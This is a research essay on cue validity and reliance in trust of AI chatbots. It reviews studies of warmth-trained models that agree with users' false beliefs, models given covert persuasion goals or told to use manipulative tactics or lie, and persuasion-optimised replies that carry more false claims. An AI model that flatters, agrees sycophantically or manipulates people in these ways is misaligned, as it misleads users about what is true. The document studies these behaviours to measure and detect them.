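Researchers measuring politeness have to separate it from warmth, agreement and flattery, which often accompany it. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that there might be a misunderstanding and that the Earth is a sphere. The reply is polite because it softens the correction, but it isn't especially warm. The model trained for warmth says it is so sorry he feels that way, then tells him he is right. The sympathy is warmth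 and the "you're right" is agreement. A model could express sympathy about his mood and still tell him that the Earth is round. Calling his question a great one would have been flattery.

Agreement differs from the other cues because it can be good evidence. As an invented example, suppose a model agrees with 95 of a user's 100 right beliefs and 30 of her 100 wrong ones. When it agrees with her, she is right 76% of the time. If the model becomes more accommodating and agrees with 41 of the wrong ones, that falls to 70%. AI researchers call the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong sycophancy. It makes agreement a less valid cue, but users still find agreement just as pleasant.

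### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the meaning or facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested the original and warm versions of each model on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warm training raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by more in some circumstances:

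| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.

Any training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on one test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but the average effect was still 7 points after adjusting for length. Telling a model to be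 warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The models became less accurate even though the replies they were trained on were meant to keep every fact. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that in the human writing from which models first learn, warm language often comes with a reluctance to contradict, so training that strengthens one would also strengthen the other. If that is right, the models learned this reluctance from people, and politeness may never have been a very good guide to accuracy when the truth was unwelcome.

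A user choosing between a warm model and its original should expect fewer mistakes from the original. But the experiment compares versions of a model, so it doesn't show that a given version's warmest answers are its least accurate. Within one version, warmth could be worthless as a cue, or even slightly helpful if the model gives curt answers to questions it handles poorly. The results also don't show that warmth has to reduce accuracy. Commercial developers use more elaborate training, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

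Companies have an obvious motive to make chatbots warm, since people like warm chatbots and come back to them. Under the proposed definition, this motive alone doesn't make the warmth manipulative. If a company would keep the warmth even if it made nobody more likely to believe the answers, then its effect on beliefs isn't the reason for it. The company may still be to blame for the extra errors, particularly since they are most common when users are sad.

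### Whether warmth makes people believe more

Warmth creates a mismatch only if people also give it too much weight. Liao and Sundar's participants found misinformation more credible when it came from a chattier assistant, but chattiness isn't quite the same as warmth, and a more direct test suggests the opposite.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for its risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Then they talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts were exaggerating. Every participant got the same arguments, but the assistant was either neutral or warm, and it either did or didn't contextualise the arguments by explaining them in terms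 of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

The plain assistant, with neither warmth nor contextualisation added, was the most persuasive. Adding either one alone reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points. With both added, the assistant was roughly as persuasive as the plain version. These differences had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

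The 7-point effects are not very secure. They are smaller than the study was designed to detect reliably, and they are no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the length and readability of the answers, which changed along with the style. Participants rated even the neutral assistant as fairly warm, so the experiment compares a pleasant assistant with an effusive one and can't show what would happen with a rude one.

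"Warm" here meant a greeting that praised the question, plus emojis. That is closer to flattery than to the sympathy in Ibrahim and colleagues' training examples, and it may have seemed unprofessional in a discussion of flood budgets. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may also have made the assistant seem to be selling something. If so, people took the flattery as a cue to the assistant's motives and discounted what it said, as is sensible with a salesperson.

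The assistant never agreed with participants' opinions, because it didn't know what they had decided. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people put too much trust in a model that tells them they are right, which is where warm training did some of its worst damage. It also doesn't show whether anyone relied on warmth too much or too little, because the imaginary city has no correct budget. A version with real questions and known answers could measure both, if it varied sympathy, praise and agreement separately.

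## What experiments on AI influence have measured

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues asked questions that, unlike the one about the flood barrier, had known answers, and they decided in advance how often the AI would be right. This fixed the validity of one cue, and they measured how much people relied on it, which provides most of the information needed to detect a mismatch between the two. Two larger studies of AI persuasion provide better evidence on whether a model uses a cue because it influences people.

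### Advisers with a fixed record

Participants first answered 30 hard two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (it falls). On average, participants got about half of the questions right, as they would have by guessing.

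Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5, and answered them again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, every adviser argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how many people switched answers.

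In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 95% of those with a helpful adviser switched answers, compared with 80% for the mixed adviser and 61% for the unhelpful one. Because they had been unsure, about 40% would have switched by chance. In the second experiment, participants never saw the correct answers, and the adviser's record made no difference. The share who switched was 90% with the helpful adviser, 88% with the mixed one and 89% with the unhelpful one.

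In their third experiment, "Cue Validity", Jones and colleagues dropped the mixed adviser and randomly chose which of the 420 participants got feedback. The fifth question was now the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone it persuaded gave up a correct one. About half of the participants had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct.

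| What participants got | Persuaded after four right recommendations | Persuaded after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The differences in the two rows without feedback are small enough to be due to chance.

### Which cue people relied on

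The cue here is the adviser's choice of answer, and the criterion is which answer is right. Over the first four questions, the correlation between them was 1 for the helpful adviser, 0 for the mixed one and −1 for the unhelpful one. With only two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can pick the other answer. The mixed adviser should be ignored, yet it persuaded 80% of its participants in the first experiment. This mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because participants had little chance to learn that the mixed adviser's choices were worthless. An adviser who is right 70% of the time will also get exactly two out of four questions right about a quarter of the time.

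The unhelpful adviser gives clearer evidence. Participants in the first experiment saw it get the first four questions wrong, and they later rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale. It still persuaded 61% of them on the fifth question, well above the 40% expected by chance.

In the hint version, every hint had the same wording, so participants could not have learned from tone which advisers to trust. They could learn only from which answers the assistant had picked and whether those answers had turned out to be right. With feedback, that was enough for them to distinguish the helpful hints (25%) from the unhelpful ones (6%).

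The gap was wider in conversation, at 46 percentage points against 19 with hints, but people followed hints much less overall, so comparing odds is fairer. A record of four right answers rather than four wrong ones multiplied the odds of persuasion by about 7.6 in conversation and 5.2 with hints, and the experiment was too small to show whether these differ. Jones and colleagues conclude that people may have learned how valid the assistant's choices were without developing special trust by talking to it. This is plausible but uncertain, because when the researchers measured how far people's confidence had moved, instead of whether they switched, the record did matter more in conversation, though the difference was only just significant.

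Conversations also persuaded more people than hints did, 42% compared with 17% when averaged over all conditions. The hints gave no reasons, so the difference could come from the arguments, their length or their tone.

The fourth experiment suggests that people weren't relying only on an adviser's record. Some of the advisers were other participants, who also argued for answers the researchers had assigned. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. If people had relied only on the record, a good one should have helped the human advisers as much as it helped GPT-5.

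One explanation is that the human advisers undermined their good records by making bad arguments. Even when arguing for a true answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations (one claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall"), compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Participants may also expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so give its past accuracy more weight.

### What feedback teaches

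Jones and colleagues say that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their first two experiments fit this well. Feedback lowered the share of people the unhelpful adviser persuaded by 28 points, from 89% to 61%, but raised the helpful adviser's share by only five. The third experiment fits less well, because feedback raised the helpful adviser's share by 29 points and lowered the unhelpful one's by 27. People who are very sure of an answer may need evidence that an adviser is good before they change their minds.

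The 67% who followed a helpful adviser on the fifth question relied on a cue that had been right four times out of four, and lost a right answer as a result. Every helpful adviser in this experiment went on to argue for a falsehood, like the man in Gorin's case who gives sound advice so that you will believe a later lie. People learn from feedback how valid a cue has been, but this helps them only as long as the source keeps behaving the same way.

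Participants had some resistance to false arguments even without feedback. In first conversations, before the adviser had any record, advisers in the first two experiments persuaded 84% of the people who disagreed with them when arguing for the truth and 57% when arguing for a falsehood. This advantage for the truth didn't clearly reappear in first conversations in the third experiment (65% against 59%). When the researchers combined all four experiments, the advantage was about 17 points with people who were 90% confident in their own answer and about one point with people who were 50% confident.

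Hints showed no such advantage, so the advantage must have come from the conversations. The models used mathematics and general principles more often when they argued for true answers, and more often began by granting that the participant had a point when they argued for false ones. A calculation in these conversations was therefore some evidence that the adviser was right. But flattery was the style most consistently associated with success, and the researchers report no link between flattery and truth. They didn't assign flattery at random, so they can't say that it caused anyone to switch.

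Without feedback, people did not draw a conclusion about the adviser. They resisted many of the unhelpful adviser's false claims in the first four conversations, but by the fifth they trusted it as much as ever. In earlier experiments that Jones and colleagues describe, people did learn which advisers were good without being given the answers. But those advisers estimated dates, and an error such as dating the American constitution to 1450 is obvious in a way that a wrong choice between two options is not.

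Ordinary chatbot users are often in a similar position. Someone who takes advice about a diet or a job application may wait months for the result, and then can't tell whether the advice caused it.

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21, and they earned nothing extra for being right. People with more at stake might check more carefully. In the fourth experiment, American adults with an average age of 37 also relied more on an AI with a better record. But they all got feedback, so the evidence that people can't learn without feedback comes only from the students.

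### Counting tactics

Akbulut and colleagues studied what a model says to change people's minds, rather than its accuracy. They asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for their views on a public policy, an investment or a nutritional supplement. Some participants then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone.

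The researchers had another language model search the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, which they call "manipulative cues". These are appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal.

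Using more tactics didn't reliably bring more success. Among people who started out on the opposite side of the policy question, 31% changed sides after reading the cards and 46% after talking to the model that had only a goal. The model instructed to manipulate used tactics more than three times as often, but about 49% changed sides after talking to it, which is not significantly more. It did better on some measures in the investment and supplement tasks, but the researchers didn't count tactics there.

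People changed their views less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, so they don't show what effect each tactic had. For example, a model may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting persuasion.

Counting tactics does not measure whether they are valid. Suppose a bat bites a man on a Friday evening, and he asks a chatbot whether he can wait until Monday to see a doctor. It answers that rabies is nearly always fatal once symptoms appear and that he must go tonight. The answer frightens and hurries him, but his fear fits the danger, and the urgency of the answer is a reliable cue to how little time he has.

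The definitions that Akbulut and colleagues gave the judging model treat such cases inconsistently. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so the warning about rabies should not count. But "false urgency", despite its name, covers pressing someone to act by emphasising a limited timeframe even when time really is short. Appeals to guilt count even if the person has done something wrong, and casting doubt on a news report counts even if the report is mistaken.

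Even the definition of fear appeals helps only if the judge has information about how great the danger is. One of the policies was letting the police use live facial recognition. Whether it is scaremongering to say that they will arrest innocent people depends on how often the technology makes mistakes. The researchers compared the judging model's labels with human labels, not with a record of the facts. The model matched the human labels on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set made up largely of borderline ones. Experts and laypeople also disagreed about difficult cases, perhaps partly about whether the fear or guilt was deserved.

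Counting how often a model uses urgency doesn't show whether that urgency is a reliable cue. Suppose two models each give 100 answers and urge the user to hurry in 30 of them. With the first model, there is a real deadline in 27 of those 30 cases (90%) and in seven of the other 70 (10%), so its urgency is a good sign of a deadline. With the second, there is a real deadline in three of the 30 and seven of the 70, which is 10% either way, so people who hurry because this model urges them to are relying on a worthless cue.

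The list also omits the cues that make AI text most believable, such as fluency and confidence. A model could repeatedly mislead people with falsehoods written this way and still score zero, because they need not use any of the eight tactics.

The changes of mind don't show whether people moved in the right direction, because the questions, such as whether Britain should build high-speed railways, had no agreed answers. The study therefore gives good evidence about how often a model uses certain tactics, and some evidence about how far whole conversations move people, but it doesn't measure the validity of any tactic or whether people gave it too much weight.

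### Factual claims in bulk

Facts seem to make chatbots most persuasive in political arguments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values or to supply plenty of facts and evidence. One instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible.

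The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction. The instruction to appeal to moral values did worse than the plain one. The researchers also had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations. Comparing the averages for each type of instruction, they found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the same relation among human persuaders, and attributes much of the AI's advantage over them to the number of claims it can make.

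Accuracy often fell as the number of claims rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to supply facts, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Another version of GPT-4o, which could search the web, scored the claims for accuracy. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on 198 messages, though these all came from a single, older model. If the claims were more obscure in conversations that contained many of them, some may have scored badly because the scoring model couldn't find support for them.

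The number of claims someone makes could work as a cue to how much they know. A person who can list 25 specific facts about railways without stopping seems to know about railways, and among people this is probably a fair sign, because learning that many facts takes time. In GPT-4o's conversations, a large number of claims would have been a bad sign, since claims from those conversations were 16 percentage points less likely to be accurate than claims from the others.

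But a voter who changes her mind because she has learned 15 true things about railways has responded to evidence, as people should. The conversations with many claims contained roughly 16 true claims and ten false ones, compared with fewer than eight true and about two false in the rest. They could have been more persuasive because they offered more evidence, because people believed the falsehoods, or because people assumed that anyone with so much to say must be right. Only the third explanation involves relying on the number of claims as a cue.

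Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether false claims were especially persuasive. Where the total number of claims was the same, having more false ones didn't make the AI more persuasive. So false claims weren't more effective than true ones, but they may have been less effective. That would mean people were judging the evidence to some extent, whereas if false claims worked equally well, something other than truth was persuading people. The researchers asked participants about the policies, not the individual claims, so the data don't show which claims anyone believed.

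Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so more persuasion didn't always mean less accuracy. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier, and the relation between the number of claims and their accuracy could differ in newer ones.

### Whether a cue is there because it works

One way to test the exploitation condition is to remove the goal of persuading and see whether the cue disappears. Akbulut and colleagues did something close to this in simulated conversations, with another language model playing the participant. When they told the model being tested to use manipulative tactics, 64.5% of its responses contained at least one. When they gave it only a covert goal, 22.3% did. When they asked it simply to help the participant reach a decision, 1.9% did.

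So the model used most of the tactics in the covert-goal conversations because it was trying to influence someone. This is evidence that it exploited mental shortcuts, but not that the cues it used were unreliable. A model that argues honestly for a vaccine will also mention the dangers of the disease more often than one with no position to argue. The simulated participants also seem to have prompted more tactics than real people did, since the corresponding figure with real people was 8.8%.

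Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds most. At each turn, they had two Llama models write at least a dozen replies and sent the participant the one with the highest prediction. This selection made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive. It also added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Nobody had told the models to make more claims or to be less careful. The extra claims appeared because replies with more claims tended to be more persuasive, much as the rove beetle has its smell because the smell fools ants.

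The loss of accuracy was small. When the researchers instead trained the same models to imitate conversations that had persuaded people, the models became 4.9 points more accurate but no more persuasive. Selecting for persuasion can therefore favour a cue regardless of truth, but how much accuracy falls depends on the training method.

In the experiments with advisers, the researchers built exploitation in by telling the model that it didn't matter whether its answer was correct, and that it could lie if this made its side more persuasive. Participants who had an unhelpful adviser and saw the right answers knew that it was usually wrong, but found it hard to tell whether it was misleading them deliberately. When Jones and colleagues asked them why it was wrong, they rated honest error and deliberate misleading as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

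## How a study could measure cue validity and reliance

Jones and colleagues fixed their advisers' records in advance, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't check tactics against the facts, so neither study could show how well a cue indicates truth in the answers people ordinarily get from a model. A study would need a sample of real answers to measure that, and an experiment to measure how much people rely on the cue.

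Suppose a team of researchers wants to know whether people make too much of a confident tone when a chatbot answers health questions. (All the team's figures are invented.)

### From real answers to a figure for validity

The team chooses an environment before seeing any results, because the choice can determine the verdict, as it did for the historian and the website. Here the environment is the set of answers that one version of one chatbot gives to adults' health questions in a single month. The team then draws answers at random from the conversations of users who have agreed to share them. Questions written by the researchers would be easier to get, but they might be harder or odder than the ones people ask.

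An answer about a painkiller may contain both true and false claims, so the team picks one factual claim at random from each answer. Doctors check the claim against clinical guidelines and reviews of trials. They see only a plainly worded version of it, such as "ibuprofen can raise blood pressure", because the original tone might sway them too.

Other people read the original answers and record the cues without knowing which claims are true. Someone who knew that a claim was false might mistake plain wording for bluster. Two people code each answer so that the team can see how often they disagree. They record whether the wording is confident or hedged, along with the answer's length, technical terms and references.

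The team combines the two records only at this point. Of 1,000 confident answers, 720 (72%) are right, and of 1,000 hedged answers, 700 (70%) are right. A reader therefore has reason to believe a confident answer 2 percentage points more than a hedged one. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to 6 points. This estimate is imprecise, but it is good enough if readers turn out to rely on the wording far more than that range would justify.

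### Measuring reliance on the same cue

For the experiment, the team writes two versions of each claim that differ only in how sure they sound. For example, one version is "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" and the other is "I think ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, but I'm not certain". The team randomly assigns each reader only one version. Every reader then estimates, from 0 to 100%, how likely it is that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure.

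Readers' mean belief is 62% for the hedged versions and 78% for the confident ones. The content is the same, so the confident wording raised belief by 16 points. It warranted an increase of 2 points, so the excess reliance is 14 points.

These 14 points are the sum of two errors. Readers are 6 points too sure of confident answers (78% belief against 72% accuracy) and 8 points too doubtful of hedged ones (62% against 70%). Because half the answers in the sample are confident, the errors nearly cancel out, leaving average belief at 70% and average accuracy at 71%. A researcher who asked only how far people trust the chatbot would conclude that they trust it about the right amount.

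*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of warm and neutral chatbots, records whether each participant chose the same answer as the chatbot. This is a good measure of what people do, but the 2-point difference in accuracy between confident and hedged answers can't be subtracted from a difference in acceptance rates, because acceptance also depends on how sure a person needs to be. Suppose one reader accepts any answer she thinks is more likely true than not. If confident wording raises her belief from 62% to 78%, she accepts every answer in both cases, and her acceptance rate doesn't reflect the 16-point change. Another reader is perfectly calibrated, believing confident answers at 72% and hedged ones at 70%, but he accepts only answers he is at least 71% sure of. He accepts every confident answer and no hedged ones, so his acceptance rates differ by 100 points even though his excess reliance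 is zero.

Trust ratings have a similar drawback. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, and trusted random citations less than accurate ones. These ratings show that citations affect trust, but not whether they raise it too much, because nobody can say what trust rating an answer deserves when it has a 72% chance of being right.

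Belief ratings aren't perfect either, because people can type any number. Paying readers according to the Brier score gives them a reason to state the probability they believe. The team should still record acceptance, since a false belief about a drug does most of its harm when somebody takes the drug.

An average of 16 points could also come from half the readers moving by 32 points and the other half not moving. The first half would rely on the wording too much, by 30 points, and the second half slightly too little. Each reader should therefore judge enough claims for the team to estimate that reader's reliance separately. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) note in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that lens model studies mostly report judgements pooled across people.

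### When several cues go together

Tone is only one of the cues the team recorded, and real answers don't vary them one at a time. Psychologists analyse several cues at once with the lens model equation, which splits a person's accuracy into parts. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, describe the two regressions behind it. One predicts the criterion from the cues, and the other predicts the person's judgements from the same cues. Here the criterion is whether a claim is true, and the judgements are a reader's stated beliefs about the answers in their original wording. The equation is:

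rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | Definition | What it measures here |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ (achievement) | Correlation between the reader's beliefs and the truth | How well she tells true claims from false ones |
| Rₑ (predictability) | Correlation between the truth and the first regression's predictions | How well all the cues together indicate truth |
| Rₛ (consistency) | Correlation between her beliefs and the second regression's predictions | How steadily she follows the cues |
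| G (matching) | Correlation between the two sets of predictions | How closely her use of the cues agrees with what they indicate |
| C (unmodelled agreement) | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | Whether she picks up something else, such as a fact she already knew |

According to Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, C is usually small, about 0.08 on average. If C is 0, Rₑ is 0.5, Rₛ is 0.8 and G is 0.6, then the reader's achievement is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. Perfect matching (G = 1) would raise it to 0.40 and perfect consistency (Rₛ = 1) only to 0.30, so she would gain more from learning which cues to follow than from following her present ones more consistently.

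The regressions help most when cues are correlated. Suppose answers that give a precise dose are right more often, and confident answers are more likely to give one. Precision correlates with truth at 0.30 and with confidence at 0.60, and confidence correlates with truth at 0.18. A regression that predicts truth from both cues gives confidence a weight of zero, because its correlation with precision fully accounts for its correlation with truth (0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18). Confidence is a weak but useful cue on its own, but it adds nothing for a reader who can see whether the answer gives a precise dose.

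This affects the 14-point estimate of excess reliance. The experiment changed only the wording, so the matching figure for the real answers is the difference in accuracy between confident and hedged answers that are otherwise alike. If the 2-point difference disappears when the team compares equally precise answers, readers who notice the dose have no reason to rely more on confident wording, and their excess reliance is 16 points. For readers who don't notice it, confident wording still predicts 2 points of extra accuracy, so their excess reliance remains 14 points.

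G can't replace this comparison. A reader who ignores doses and relies only on confidence gets a G of 0.6, the correlation between the two cues, even though confidence has no weight of its own. If confidence were the only cue, G would be 1 whether it moved a reader by 2 points or by 16, because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the response. Athanasou and Kaufmann (2015) make a similar objection in *Probability of Responding*, arguing that a correlation doesn't measure accuracy, and prefer to count how often a person's judgements are correct. The equation is useful for finding which part of a judgement has gone wrong, but the subtraction is better for measuring a mismatch.

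Adding more cues also has a drawback, because a regression with many cues will fit some of the chance patterns in its sample. When *Represented but misread* used 34 properties of 300 short chat messages to predict whether a person or an AI had written them, Rₑ was 0.56. It dropped to 0.40 on messages left out of the fitting. The health team should likewise test its regressions on answers it has set aside.

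### Warranted cues and trust in AI

*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) calls a cue to a system's trustworthiness "warranted" if its creator uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the model, and it leads the intended users to trust that quality about as much as they should. The second condition is close to cue validity, and the third rules out a mismatch between validity and reliance. The paper's main example is an imaginary symptom checker, whose designers have to decide what to show to patients and what to show to doctors.

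To test the third condition, Liao and Sundar suggest changing the quality of the model and measuring whether users' trust changes with it. The health team instead changes the cue and keeps the quality of the claims the same. Each test can catch what the other misses. If one version of the chatbot is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and people trust both equally because both sound assured, the first test shows that tone doesn't convey the difference in accuracy. But people might trust the better version more for another reason, such as its clearer arguments, and still give too much weight to tone in both versions, which the second test can detect.

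They also recommend "expensive" cues, such as outside audits and thorough documentation, because these are harder to fake. But, as with polished answers on the question site, an expensive cue helps only if it is harder to produce for those who lack the quality it signals. A rich company with a poor model can pay for an impressive display of how the model reaches its answers, while an honest accuracy figure may cost little. Audits are a better example, provided bad models fail them.

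Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, built a model of trust on Brunswik's lens, with a system's actual trustworthiness as the criterion. How accurately people judge that trustworthiness depends on whether relevant cues are available, whether people detect them, and how they use them. If the hedges had no effect on some readers, those readers may have judged them uninformative or not seen them, so the health team should ask afterwards what they noticed.

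In this model, however, actual trustworthiness depends on what each person requires. A novice might reasonably trust a diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who does better without it might want 95%. Those requirements matter when deciding whether to use a system, but they don't affect whether a particular claim is true, such as the claim that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. Schlicker and colleagues present a theory and report no experiment. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) applies their model to how students and employees see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, including how much they think each one makes up. To show that these perceptions are wrong, a study would also have to count how much each chatbot makes up.

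### Testing for exploitation

Excess reliance alone doesn't show manipulation, because it doesn't test the exploitation condition. Readers' excess reliance would be 14 points whether the chatbot got its tone from encyclopaedias or from training that rewarded the tone for persuading people. Liao and Sundar's truthfulness condition can't replace a test of exploitation, because it concerns deceptive intentions, which the exploitation condition doesn't require.

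One test compares the model before and after training on approval. The team gives both versions the same questions and codes the answers blind, as before. Suppose both versions are right 71% of the time. The earlier one sounds confident in 35% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, and the later one in 51% and 48%. Training has then increased confident wording more in wrong answers than in right ones. The later version's rates produce the 72% and 70% accuracy given above for confident and hedged answers. In the earlier version, confident answers were right 85% of the time and hedged ones 65%, a difference of 20 points, so readers who moved by 16 points would have relied on the wording slightly too little.

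This still doesn't show that the tone spread because raters liked it, since training changes many things at once. The team needs a third version, trained in the same way except that the raters saw every answer rewritten in the same neutral tone. If that version sounds confident in, say, 37% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones, the raters' response to tone explains most of the change. A training experiment in *Represented but misread* also isolated one factor, by adding 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to otherwise identical training data. The model became better at recognising AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it got human and AI writing the wrong way round. The effect of approval training on tone might also differ by topic, for example between drugs and diets, so the team should compare the versions on each.

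The 16 points show that the tone moves users as well as raters.

Developers don't always release the earlier version, but a second test needs only the finished model. It measures whether the model sounds more confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The team can estimate how likely an error is by asking each question many times and checking how often the answers contradict one another. Suppose the model sounds confident in 45% of its answers to questions it answers consistently, and in 60% of its answers to questions where it contradicts itself. It would be hard to argue that the tone was there because it indicated truth. The cause could still be innocent, because the model may contradict itself most on obscure topics, and the texts it learned from may discuss those topics in an assured, scholarly way.

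Finding that a confident tone is no more common in wrong answers wouldn't rule out manipulation. Training can reward a confident tone everywhere, which makes the tone useless as a sign of accuracy without making it more common in wrong answers. In the team's data, confident answers are right slightly more often than hedged ones, so the tone doesn't rise with error overall. It might still rise with error on one kind of question and fall on another, as with the facts and legal citations in the earlier table, and the overall figure would hide this. The comparison of versions is stronger evidence than the link between tone and error, although a company's records of why it chose a tone could be better than either.

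### Errors that could produce the result

The 14 points depend on a long chain of measurements, and some mistakes would create a mismatch or hide one.

Some claims cannot be checked against a ground truth. Doctors may be unable to settle whether a new supplement helps people sleep, and "this diet is worth trying" depends partly on what the person wants. The team can score the factual parts of such advice, or wait for results where a trial is under way. Otherwise it can calculate how much the unsettled claims could change the result. Suppose doctors can settle only 900 of each 1,000 claims, and find that 72% of the settled confident claims and 70% of the settled hedged ones are true, as before. If all the unsettled confident claims were true and all the unsettled hedged ones false, the confident claims would be true almost 12 percentage points more often than the hedged ones. In the reverse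 case, they would be true about 8 points less often. The excess reliance would then lie between about 4 and 24 points, so readers would be relying on the wording too much even under the assumption most favourable to them.

Filling the gaps with an expert's opinion would measure agreement with that expert, which is not the same as accuracy. In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues include, 13 physicians judged the severity of heart failure, and the correlation with the criterion, another physician's judgement, was 0.62. In another, three pathologists judged the severity of cancer from biopsy slides, and the correlation with the criterion, how many months the patients lived, was about zero. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but they illustrate the two kinds of criterion. If doctors tend to believe confident statements, using their impressions as ground truth would make confidence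 look like a valid cue.

AI judges could cause the same error on a larger scale. A team with 100,000 claims would want a language model to check them, and such models respond to cues too. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o compared pairs of stories. When labels attributed the first story to a person and the second to an AI, it preferred the first 78% of the time. With the labels swapped, it preferred the first 62% of the time. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges' explanations almost never mention such labels, so reading the explanations would rarely reveal the problem. In *Represented but misread*, models judging whether hotel reviews were genuine treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail were almost unrelated to whether a review was genuine.

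A small bias of this kind matters a great deal when the true difference is 2 points. If an AI judge marks one in ten confident-sounding false claims as true and makes no other mistakes, confident answers will appear to be right 74.8% of the time, and the measured difference will be 4.8 points. Random mistakes do less harm, since a judge that gets one claim in ten wrong regardless of tone would only shrink the difference to 1.6 points.

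Showing the judge only the bare claims removes most of the effect that an answer's tone could have on its verdicts. Doctors should also recheck a random sample of its verdicts on confident answers and another on hedged answers, so the team can correct for any difference in error rates between the two. Asking the judge whether it noticed the tone is not enough. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested models on 500 scenarios and found that a model's ability to identify a cue doesn't show how much the cue affects its judgement.

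Rewriting an answer to change its tone can also change its content. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 readers with experience of machine learning rated AI-edited research abstracts as clearer and more trustworthy than the human originals. But the AI had instructions to state each paper's aims, results and conclusions in 150 to 200 words, so it may have added or dropped information, and the readers may have been responding to that. Even adding a single hedge can change a claim. "Ibuprofen may raise blood pressure" could mean that the speaker is unsure, or that the drug does this to some people. The team's hedge, "I think", avoids this ambiguity because it is about the speaker. Before the experiment, people who don't know its purpose should check that both versions make the same claim.

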